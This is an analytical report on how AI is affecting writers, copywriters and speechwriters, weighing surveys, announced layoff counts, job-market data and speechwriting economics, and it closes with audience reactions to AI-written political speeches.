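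The role of AI is much clearer in the case of a writer the BBC called Benjamin Miller. In early 2023 he led a team of more than 60 writers and editors that produced articles promoting a company that resells data. A manager told him that the company wanted to use AI to cut costs, and a month later it introduced an automated system. Within months, ChatGPT was writing whole articles. The company fired most of the team and had the rest edit the output to make it sound more human. By 2024 it had laid off everyone but Miller, who spent his days correcting ChatGPT's text.

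On Miller's team, using AI to do people's work led to displacement in about a year. This resembles the model by Demirer and colleagues, in which software does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last.

Other copywriters have kept their clients or won them back. The blogger behind disassociated, who works part-time as a copywriter and constantly worries about AI, says their employer has so far persuaded clients to keep using people. In an online discussion of Merchant's article, a full-time copywriter for software companies described clients who generate text with AI, try to improve it, give up, and commission the whole job at 2025 rates.

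That copywriter and the one who edits at a discount both have clients who started with an AI draft. The first copywriter's client threw the draft away and paid for a new text, while the second's treated it as nearly finished. A client who can recognize a bad draft is therefore worth more to a writer than one who can't, even if both use the same software.

These stories show how writers lose work, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. Merchant had asked for accounts from people who had lost jobs to AI, so he was unlikely to hear from anyone whose business was doing well. If AI had ended the careers of only 1% of America's 140,300 writers, about 1,400 people would have a story like these. Willison asks whether AI will also create jobs that suit these writers, and notes that Merchant's contributors don't seem to be finding any.

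### Commissions and income already lost

Surveys reach more people, including those with no complaints. The most detailed, *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), covers 1,190 writing professionals and, separately, 291 fiction authors, who answered online in August and September 2025. Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that matches writers with clients, paid for the survey, and the business author Josh Bernoff designed and analysed it. Gotham recruited respondents with the help of 14 supporters, including the Professional Speechwriters Association and several newsletters for writers.

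The questions to the writing professionals ranged from their own losses to their expectations for the whole trade:

| Subject | Who answered | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for their own work | 806 freelancers and staff of agencies with up to ten people | 45% reduced by AI, 6% increased | Own experience |
| Their own income | The same 806 | 40% reduced by AI, 7% increased | Own experience |
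| Whether their organisation had laid off writers, expecting AI to make the others more productive | Staff of companies and larger agencies | 10% yes, 17% don't know | Observation at work |
| Writers they know who lost a job because of AI | All | 43% know at least one | Second-hand |
| Whether AI had made them consider giving up their career | All | 25% agreed | Intention |
| Executives replacing writers with AI | All | 79% very or extremely concerned | Fear |
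| Opportunities for writers in the next five years | All | 73% expect fewer, 16% more | Forecast |

The first two rows are the best evidence of displacement here, because people know whether they are earning less, even if they don't always know why. Bernoff asked, "What impact has AI had on your income as a freelancer or agency worker?", so respondents had to judge the cause themselves. A blogger whose client cancelled a monthly order might blame ChatGPT when the cause was a change in Google's rankings or a smaller marketing budget.

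Bernoff also didn't ask how much income people had lost, so the answers are consistent with either a mild slump or a crisis. If all 806 earned the same and every reported gain or loss was 10%, freelancers as a group would have lost about 3% of their income. If every change was 50%, they would have lost about 17%.

The survey excluded anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week. This was a sensible way to keep out hobbyists, but it also excluded any copywriter whose workload had fallen from thirty hours to eight. The survey also missed people who had already left for another trade. But writers with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

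Respondents were 51 years old on average, and only 1% were under 25. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about the beginners whose employment has fallen most in payroll data.

#### Whether using AI protects income

Bernoff classes 15% of respondents as "advanced" users, who use AI every day and for at least six kinds of task a week. Their median income was $120,100, compared with $73,400 for respondents who rarely or never use it. He concludes that writers who avoid AI risk being left behind.

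The income gap is weak evidence for that advice. Copy editors and journalists were least likely to use AI, while people who write articles for executives used it most, so part of the gap may come from pay differences between these kinds of work. Writers with well-paying clients may also have more money and time to try new software. Bernoff did not follow anyone over time, so his data can't show whether writers' incomes rose after they adopted AI.

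Advanced users who freelanced or worked at small agencies were more likely to say AI had lowered their income (31%) than raised it (25%). Those who rarely or never use AI reported worse results, with 44% reporting lower income and 1% higher. Advanced users were also about as likely as everyone else to have considered leaving the profession.

Some of the benefit may also go to employers and clients. In the whole sample, 23% said managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time with AI, compared with 37% of advanced users.

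#### Layoffs at respondents' own workplaces

The 10% figure is the share of respondents who reported layoffs, not the share of jobs lost. A company that dismissed two of its fifty writers would count the same as Miller's employer, which dismissed almost everyone. Several respondents may also work for the same company. Bernoff did not ask freelancers this question, so the result misses staff who lost their jobs and then went freelance.

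Far more people know someone who has lost a job to AI. Bernoff's headline is that nearly half of writers "have seen AI kill a friend's job", but a small number of losses can produce that figure. For example, if every writer knows 50 others, 1.1% of writers have lost a job to AI, and the losses are spread evenly, the chance of knowing at least one such person is 1 − 0.989^50, or about 42%. The real losses could be larger or smaller, since writers know different numbers of colleagues and may be wrong about why a friend lost a job.

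### Fears and forecasts

Although 79% worry about executives replacing writers, only 10% have seen it happen at their own workplace, so the first figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of lost jobs. The worry may still be well founded, since layoffs could come later or employers could stop hiring.

Writers' pessimism is also a poor guide to which of them are losing work. In Bernoff's survey, 80% of speechwriters expected opportunities for writers to decline, as did 76% of PR and communications professionals and 68% of content marketing writers. Yet content writing is the kind of writing that has declined most on Upwork. Content writers may have been less pessimistic because they adapted to AI sooner. The question was about professional writers in general, so respondents who expected a decline were not necessarily worried about their own work.

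Danish communication professionals were also more worried about their field than about themselves. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University, surveyed 155 of them in November and December 2025, including speechwriters, copywriters, PR advisers and journalists. It recruited them through Rhetor, a rhetoric consulting firm. On average, the respondents were 50 years old and had worked in the field for 18 years.

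Almost all respondents (92%) used AI at work, and 49% used it to write first drafts. Most (82%) said their productivity had risen, and none said it had fallen. On average, they thought AI could automate a little under a third of their work. They were moderately concerned about AI replacing jobs in their field, but less concerned about their own jobs.

TEXT suggests that this may be a "third-person effect", in which people think a danger applies more to others than to themselves. The respondents could also be right. If beginners are the ones losing out, as American payroll data suggest, a communications adviser with 18 years of experience has some reason to worry more about the field than about their own job. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and its published results contain no figures for lost work or income.

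British evidence on writers' fears about AI comes mostly from novelists, whose work has little in common with copywriting. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that respondents considered genre fiction writers the most vulnerable, and 66% described romance authors as "extremely threatened". A third of the novelists used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.

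Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026) is a second round of Bernoff's survey, with results due in early 2027. If it repeats the questions on demand and income, it could show whether more freelancers are losing work. Ideally the same people would answer both surveys, because writers who have since quit the profession will probably not respond.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

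Employers know more than their staff about why they cut jobs, and some cite AI as a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give.

The total for all of 2025 was 54,836 cuts attributed to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The number has since risen sharply but unevenly:

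| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| January to July | 112,713 | 24% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

The November and year-to-date figures come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's count. May and November together account for 42% of the year's AI-related cuts. A few large employers can cause jumps like these, so a journalist could argue that AI layoffs are over or just beginning, depending on whether they cite October or November.

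The share of job cuts attributed to AI has also risen because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts through November, down 41% from the same period in 2025. Cuts not attributed to AI roughly halved, mainly because job cuts in government fell by 92%. The share attributed to AI therefore more than quadrupled, from about 5% to 21%, while the number of those cuts grew by a factor of about 2.6.

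*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's figures imply about 193,000 from 2023 to October 2026, so Goldman's count is roughly 8% higher.

#### How many of them were writers

These reports don't break down either count by occupation. Challenger sorts cuts by industry, and its nearest category, media, had 6,305 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 63% from a year earlier. That total includes cuts made for any reason and affecting any kind of employee, including camera operators and advertising sales staff. News organisations, which are part of the category, cut 2,450 jobs, up 9%.

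American employers have about 360,000 writers and PR specialists on staff, or around 0.2% of all jobs. If they made up the same share of Goldman's figure of 208,000 AI-related layoffs, roughly 400 of them lost their jobs. Even if they were laid off at ten times the rate of other workers, the total would be about 4,000, or just over 1% of these staff in three and a half years. The true number is unknown, but announced layoffs would have to be extremely concentrated in these occupations to account for a large decline in their employment.

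Most of the employers that have been most open about AI weren't talking about writers. 中财网 names the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian among those that have announced large AI-related layoffs in 2026. It also mentions Procter & Gamble, which plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

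Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The marketing finding is more relevant to copywriters than the national layoff count, because marketing departments employ many of them, but it covers a broad field in which many people write very little.

### Why the counts can mislead

Employers can name AI when something else is the main reason for a layoff. Challenger records the reasons employers state and does not check them, according to the publication Human Resources Director. A chief executive who overhired in 2021 may prefer to announce an AI transformation rather than admit the mistake. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told the publication that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a mass scale.

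One useful test is whether the employer can say which work AI has taken over. Human Resources Director argues that a plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Miller's employer would pass this test because ChatGPT took over writing his team's articles, but a company that dismissed its communications team and cited only "AI efficiencies" would fail it.

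People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it doesn't take over their work. Andy Challenger said in April 2026 that the money for some roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. For example, if a company closes its staff magazine to pay for computing power, the editor loses a job because of AI, even though no software edits the magazine. A count of layoffs can't distinguish this from a case like Miller's.

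Announced job cuts are also plans, and the actual losses can happen at a different time. Procter & Gamble's cuts extend to 2030. Managers may drop part of such a plan if sales improve or if the software works less well than they expected.

The counts can also be much too low. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's figure of 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, Goldman estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 lost jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the average of 5,000 announced layoffs a month. The 11,000 is an estimate rather than a count, but the gap suggests that employers may be reducing staff mostly without layoffs.

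Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, says media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect the copyright in their products. Marketing agencies also have a reason to keep quiet, since clients who learn that software writes their copy may ask for a lower price or do the work themselves. Miller had signed a non-disclosure agreement and asked the BBC not to name his employer, so his team's dismissal would be hard for a researcher to trace.

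Neither count includes freelancers, because a client who stops ordering their articles doesn't lay anyone off. Most American writers are self-employed, so the 40% in Bernoff's survey who reported lower income is a more informative figure for them than any layoff count, despite the survey's weaknesses.

### Whether the skills can survive without the jobs

In an article in Strategic, Sharon O'Dea accepts that communication will continue to require empathy, judgement and an understanding of the organisation, but she disputes that this makes jobs secure. An employer may still need people with these skills, but fewer of them than before.

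O'Dea earns a living in this field, is enthusiastic about AI and uses it heavily. But O'Dea was also a founding member of the CIPR panel that published *Humans Still Needed*, and is partly arguing against how colleagues have interpreted that report's message.

Part of the argument is that organisations have long wanted more communication than they would pay for. In surveys of internal communicators that O'Dea cites, 89% expected demand for their work to rise in 2018, but only 21% expected a bigger budget. In 2024 the figures were 84% and 21%. An employer could use AI to produce more newsletters with the same staff, or the same number with fewer staff. Whether the extra demand protects jobs therefore depends on whether employers will pay for it.

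Communicators often expect AI to take over routine writing and leave them free to advise management. O'Dea doubts that employers want this advice. In 2026 research by the consulting firm Gallagher, 73% of internal communicators wanted to act as strategic consultants, while 18% regularly did so. Almost half still mostly sent out announcements. O'Dea sees no reason why automating the writing that employers now pay for should persuade them to start paying for advice.

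Executives also seem to value their communications staff less than those staff assume. O'Dea cites a survey by HarrisX and Ragan in which 13% of communications leaders feared that AI would replace them, while 31% of chief executives believed AI platforms would soon be more valuable than in-house teams or agencies. Many of the chief executives also preferred AI for drafting speeches. These are opinions, not decisions to cut staff, and the executives may not have tried the products on a difficult assignment.

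*AI and the Writing Profession with Josh Bernoff*, a podcast recorded in December 2025, before O'Dea's article, presents a more optimistic case. The hosts describe writers who use AI to research and outline faster so that they can spend more time on judgement, originality and voice. Respondents to the Danish survey similarly said that the last 20% of their tasks needs human judgement and creativity. Bernoff says that companies that cut staff and expect those who remain to make up the difference with AI are heading for disaster, though he offers no data on companies that have tried it.

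Gallagher's figures fit this view and O'Dea's equally well. Only 18% of internal communicators regularly advise management, perhaps because nobody asks the others to, or perhaps because the others are too busy with announcements. If they are too busy, AI would remove the obstacle. Marketing, PR and brand strategy gained share on Upwork while content writing lost it, which is some evidence that organisations will pay for advice.

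Even if employers do want more advice, they may not want enough of it to keep everyone. Suppose a communications department has seven people who mainly write and three who mainly advise. If AI lets two people do the writing of seven, the department needs work for eight advisers to keep all ten jobs. Even if it doubled its advisers to six, it would still shrink by two. The five displaced writers would also have to be able to advise, which is easier for someone who already knows the managers than for someone hired a year ago to write the newsletter.

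## Speechwriting

No official series counts speechwriters separately, because American statistics group them with novelists, copywriters and other writers. The evidence comes from surveys, job advertisements and speechwriters' own reports. Much of it comes from people who have speeches, AI training or marketing to sell.

### The HarrisX–Ragan survey

According to HarrisX's *AI IS RESHAPING THE COMMUNICATIONS INDUSTRY* (November 2025), 57% of chief executives would rather get an important speech from a custom-trained AI tool than from "a top communications professional with no AI support". HarrisX, a polling firm, and Ragan Communications, a trade publisher, surveyed 400 American executives online between August and October 2025.

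Only 125 of the 400 respondents were chief executives, so the 57% represents about 71 people. HarrisX's margin of error of 4.9 points applies to the whole sample. For the 125 chief executives, it is about 9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 66%, even if they were a random sample of chief executives.

PR Daily's *This is how CEOs view communicators as AI use becomes near universal*, an article from one of Ragan's own news sites, describes the choice in more detail. The AI would have learned from every speech the executive had ever given and every article they had ever written. The alternative was a "top-tier communicator" who wasn't using AI. The headline of HarrisX's press release instead called this person a "professional human speechwriter". Ray Day, vice chair of Stagwell, the marketing group that owns HarrisX, did the same in *THE TRUST TRANSFER*. The change in wording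 matters because many good communications professionals rarely write speeches.

The comparison also left out the most likely option, a professional who uses AI. In the same survey, 95% of organisations already used AI in their communications work, so few executives will have to choose between AI and a professional who does not use it. An executive could prefer the AI for a first draft and still expect staff to correct it.

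Someone also has to build and run such a custom AI tool. David Johnson-Igra, a ghostwriter for technology executives, now sells clients a very similar tool together with his own professional editing, according to *After AI stole his clients, one Big Tech ghostwriter is using AI* (Lazzaro, 2026). He collects an executive's interviews, past writing and notes in a database and connects it to a language model, which produces a first draft for him to edit.

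Old speeches may be a poor basis for an important new one. City AM's *Donald Trump is wrong* argues that the best speeches expand the audience's sense of who the speaker is, and cites Kamala Harris's August 2024 convention speech as an example. An AI tool that imitates a leader's past speeches could easily miss what the audience doesn't yet know about that leader.

The chief executives who preferred AI did not have to read a draft, deliver it or give up a member of staff. In the same survey, 83% said they highly valued their communications teams. AI was expected to add communications jobs by 42% and to cause a net loss by 24%. But the new jobs might not suit speechwriters, since 49% thought traditional communications skills would soon matter less than writing prompts and working with data.

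#### Which chief executives HarrisX asked

David Murray, who heads the Professional Speechwriters Association, doubts that the survey reached the right people. In the association's *Human Corporate Speechwriters*, he argues that generally only the heads of Fortune 500 companies employ speechwriters, and that the head of a smaller company would welcome AI because it is better than no help at all.

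HarrisX's managing director, Dom Bartkus, told Murray that the sample mixed large, medium and small organisations. He accepted that Fortune 500 chief executives might answer differently. The overall result is consistent with such a difference. For example, if 25 of the 125 respondents ran very large companies and only 10 of them chose the AI, the overall result would still be 57% if 61 of the other 100 chose it.

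Murray's explanation for the smaller companies is less convincing, because Bartkus also said that every chief executive in the sample worked with communications professionals, either in-house or at an agency. Even the executives of smaller companies therefore had an alternative to AI.

Murray also assumes that people at the top will want something more carefully tailored than ChatGPT can write, but some clearly don't. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller told NOTUS that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator (*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*). He is only one person, and he was talking about a newspaper article rather than a speech, but he could presumably afford any ghostwriter he liked.

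### Lost income and its causes

In *AI is killing the art of speechwriting* (The Spectator, 2025), the British speechwriter Brian Jenner reports that professional writers around the world are asking where their income from speeches has gone. Despite the title, he first blames the economy and business leaders who lack the courage to say anything interesting. He thinks the trouble began long before AI, as leaders came to avoid speaking directly to an audience. Many, he says, wanted only words to go with their slides, which AI can now produce in seconds. He gives no figures, so his essay can't show how much each cause contributed.

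American speechwriters describe a similar decline in speeches. Adelizzi (2025), in *Who Wants to Be a Speechwriter in 2025?*, says few leaders outside politics still give long ones. They prefer panels and "fireside chats" (informal interviews on stage), partly because they can more easily claim afterwards that they misspoke. Murray has also noticed that the heads of big companies are giving many fewer speeches. This reduces demand for speechwriters regardless of how well AI writes.

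It also makes job advertisements hard to interpret. Adelizzi says that employers have folded speechwriting into broader jobs in executive communications, where she sees demand growing quickly. A reader who commented on her article searched LinkedIn and found more traditional speechwriting jobs under titles such as "executive communications" than under "speechwriting". A count of advertisements for speechwriters alone could therefore fall steeply even if employers were hiring as many people to write speeches as before. But the reader gave no numbers, so the newer titles may not have made up for the loss of the old one.

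AI is a more plausible cause in Johnson-Igra's case, although he can't prove it. All his clients let him go within a few weeks in April 2025, when technology companies were enthusiastic about AI writing but also cutting budgets. New clients came as complaints about poor AI text grew, and his business has revived. He used to hire other writers when he had more work than he could handle, but now he hires technical help, such as a systems engineer. Those writers have presumably lost that work.

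### The case for the speechwriter

Brent Kerrigan, who teaches courses on AI for the Professional Speechwriters Association, expects the trade to flourish. In *AI Will Lead to a Golden Age of Speechwriting*, he recalls working in a team of four speechwriters at Canada's agriculture department. They waited days for information, and each speech then needed at least a dozen signatures. He says AI would have helped with digesting long reports, translating jargon and almost everything else except the writing. In his view, it can't replace a conversation with the speaker, because a good speechwriter notices an anecdote the speaker mentions in passing, or the difference between what the speaker says in public and fears in private.

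Some of Kerrigan's evidence, however, suggests that AI could reduce the need for speechwriters. He recommends a prompt that makes a chatbot interview the speechwriter, one question at a time, to find out what the speechwriter still needs to learn. An executive could use much the same prompt without a speechwriter. And if AI can deliver in hours information that used to take weeks to gather, a department with a fixed number of speeches may not need four people to write them.

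In Gotham Ghostwriters' *Rather Than Fearing for Their Jobs, Maybe Speechwriters Should Go On Strike* (2025), Murray tells a story that supports Kerrigan. A client spent three weeks trying to get AI to write an important address to his organisation. The script sounded all right, but he felt something was missing and called a speechwriter. After talking to him for about ten minutes, she knew that it lacked his own story and the reason for holding the meeting. She said they could have written the speech together in a day. But a client who was happy with ChatGPT's version would have had no reason to call her, so speechwriters hear mainly about the failures.

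*How to Know Whether You Should Be Worried About AI*, an essay on the Professional Speechwriters Association's website, predicts that speechwriters who see themselves as typists will lose their jobs, while those who also do research, shape policy and coach the speaker will stay in demand. The essay points out that companies have always cut speechwriters early in a recession, but that this time finance departments can turn to AI instead. In that case, AI might not cause the dismissals, but it would give employers a reason not to rehire when the economy recovers.

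The association sells training in AI, so it benefits if speechwriters believe that the software will help those who learn to use it.

### One speech from interview to delivery

In a hypothetical example, the chief executive of a hospital group has to tell her staff about a merger. The table lists each stage of the speech, with invented hours for the speechwriter's work.

| Stage | What AI can do | What depends on access to the speaker | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
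|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interview | Suggest questions, transcribe the answers | Learning what she has decided and what worries her | 3 | 3 |
| Background reading | Summarise reports, explain jargon | Knowing which figures she is willing to defend | 8 | 3 |
| Choosing the argument | Propose outlines | Getting her to settle on one | 2 | 2 |
| Drafting | Write a full draft in her style | Stories that she has never written down | 9 | 4 |
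| Checking facts | Find sources, spot contradictions | Confirming private details with the people involved | 2 | 3 |
| Approval | Compare versions, combine edits | Resolving a dispute between the lawyers and the medical director | 6 | 6 |
| Rehearsal and delivery | Estimate the length, predict questions | Hearing where she stumbles and rewriting the line | 2 | 2 |

AI cuts the total from 32 hours to 23 (28%), with all the savings coming from reading and drafting. Checking takes longer because, as Kerrigan warns, AI models misquote people and make up hypothetical situations. The remaining tasks form a strong bundle, meaning they are hard to split between people, because the person who heard the chief executive's worries in the interview is also the best person to defend a sentence when the lawyers object to it.

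Someone could still lose their job because of these savings. If three speechwriters at the hospital group were fully occupied before and the number of speeches didn't change, there would now be enough work for just over two.

Speeches that involve little contact with the speaker are much more vulnerable. Kerrigan once wrote 40 to 50 speeches in two weeks for a climate conference, a pace that leaves little time to discuss each one with the speaker. If the work consisted only of the reading and drafting in the table, AI would cut it from 17 hours to 7, or by 59%.

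### Occasional commissions and staff posts

A freelancer who writes a single speech for a new client starts with no knowledge of the speaker and may talk to them only once. The client can also compare the fee directly with the cost of using a chatbot. For example, an executive might have to choose between spending two hours working with a freelancer who charges $7,500, a typical fee for a conference speech, and spending six hours writing the speech with AI. If the two speeches were equally good, the freelancer would be worth hiring only if the executive valued her time at more than $1,875 an hour.

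But if the client struggles with the software, as Murray's did, and takes 30 hours to write the speech with AI, the freelancer is worth hiring if the client's time is worth more than about $270 an hour. Freelancers therefore depend on clients who find AI difficult to use, or who can tell that a professional's speech is better and care about the difference. Neither applies to a wedding speech when the guests are friendly and the couple's stories fit into a prompt, which may be why O'Dea's friend lost that sideline first.

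Murray's objection to the HarrisX survey is little comfort to these freelancers, because the sample included some heads of small and medium-sized companies. These executives have no speechwriter on staff, so they are natural customers for a single speech.

A speechwriter on a leader's staff is harder to replace because she knows which decisions are pending, and she probably also drafts the leader's emails to employees and prepares answers for difficult meetings. Her post may be most at risk when she resigns or a new leader arrives, because the employer can then add speeches to the duties of a communications manager who uses AI. This removes a speechwriting job without anyone being dismissed.

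### Politicians and their staff

Politics still needs many formal speeches, and political consultants have adopted AI quickly. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 57% of the 213 members surveyed in March 2026 used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier. In both years, about a fifth named ad scripts, talking points or speeches among its most valuable uses. The share who named summarising research, news or transcripts rose from 24% to 37%. As in Kerrigan's account, the growth seems to be in the work that surrounds a speech.

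Only about 15% of the consultants ranked job losses among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns. But 57% of respondents were owners or partners of their firms and 2% were in entry-level jobs, so the survey mostly reached people who decide whether to cut staff. It has no separate results for speechwriters.

The Economist estimated that AI had helped to draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian version of the article. The estimate for Canada's House of Commons was one in five, according to Smith's *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (2026). Smith, who covers the Canadian parliament, suspects that this is too high, because detectors make mistakes and many members recite stock phrases from their party leaders anyway.

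A small test addresses part of that doubt. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran 600 English-language contributions to the Welsh parliament through Pangram's detector. It flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT's release and 43 of the 300 from afterwards. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Because the detector flagged none of the older contributions, its false-positive rate on such text is probably below about 1%, which is too low for stock phrases to explain the rise. New members may explain part of the increase after the election, and Allen did not choose the samples to represent all debate.

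These figures don't show whose work AI has replaced. Smith and Allen both point out that many members were already reading out scripts by party officials, civil servants or researchers. The people who wrote those scripts may still have their jobs and now be writing the prompts.

In British MPs' offices, an hour saved on a speech will probably go to constituents, because staff already have so much mail to answer. Davey (2026), who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, cites in *The Slop Gap* a survey in which 64% of MPs' staff were struggling to meet the demands of the job. Staff estimated that email had doubled in a year, partly because AI makes it so easy to write to an MP. Staffing budgets have also grown by more than 68% since 2018.

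Reliance on AI varies widely from case to case. In November 2026 a photograph showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes most of his own speeches (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*) and that nobody had used ChatGPT's suggestions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*). By this account, AI did no more than suggest edits.

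Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, seems to have relied on AI much more. Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, describes how Oliver read aloud a chatbot's remark that it was offering a more natural, flowing version of the section. A speechwriter checking the script would have deleted that line.

### How audiences react

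If audiences think less of speakers who use AI, leaders have a reason to keep paying human speechwriters. Direct evidence about speeches is lacking, but Altay and Gilardi, cited in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), found that people are sceptical of headlines with an AI label, even if the headlines are true or a person wrote them, because readers assume AI did everything. If the same holds for speeches, a leader whose aide asked ChatGPT for a few livelier phrases could suffer as much as one who had it write the whole text.

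Reactions also depend on how researchers ask. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read stories about civic issues and then learned that AI had written them. Several people in an anonymous online experiment were upset, while most of those who talked to a researcher accepted the use of AI. One possible explanation given in the study is that people are more open when anonymous. If so, employees might politely applaud a chief executive's AI-written speech and complain about it later.

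British voters seem particularly wary. Davey cites a poll in which almost half of respondents opposed any use of AI by MPs. Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* describes a study in which 80% opposed letting AI make the decisions itself. Neither figure measures how people respond to a speech they have just heard.

Listeners have long accepted that leaders employ ghostwriters, and they can object to AI only if they know or suspect that a speaker used it. A useful experiment would be to play the same recorded speech to three groups, telling the first that the speaker wrote it, the second that a speechwriter did and the third that AI did. The difference between the second and third groups' opinions of the speaker would show how much using a human ghostwriter instead of AI helps a speaker's reputation, apart from any effect on the quality of the text.
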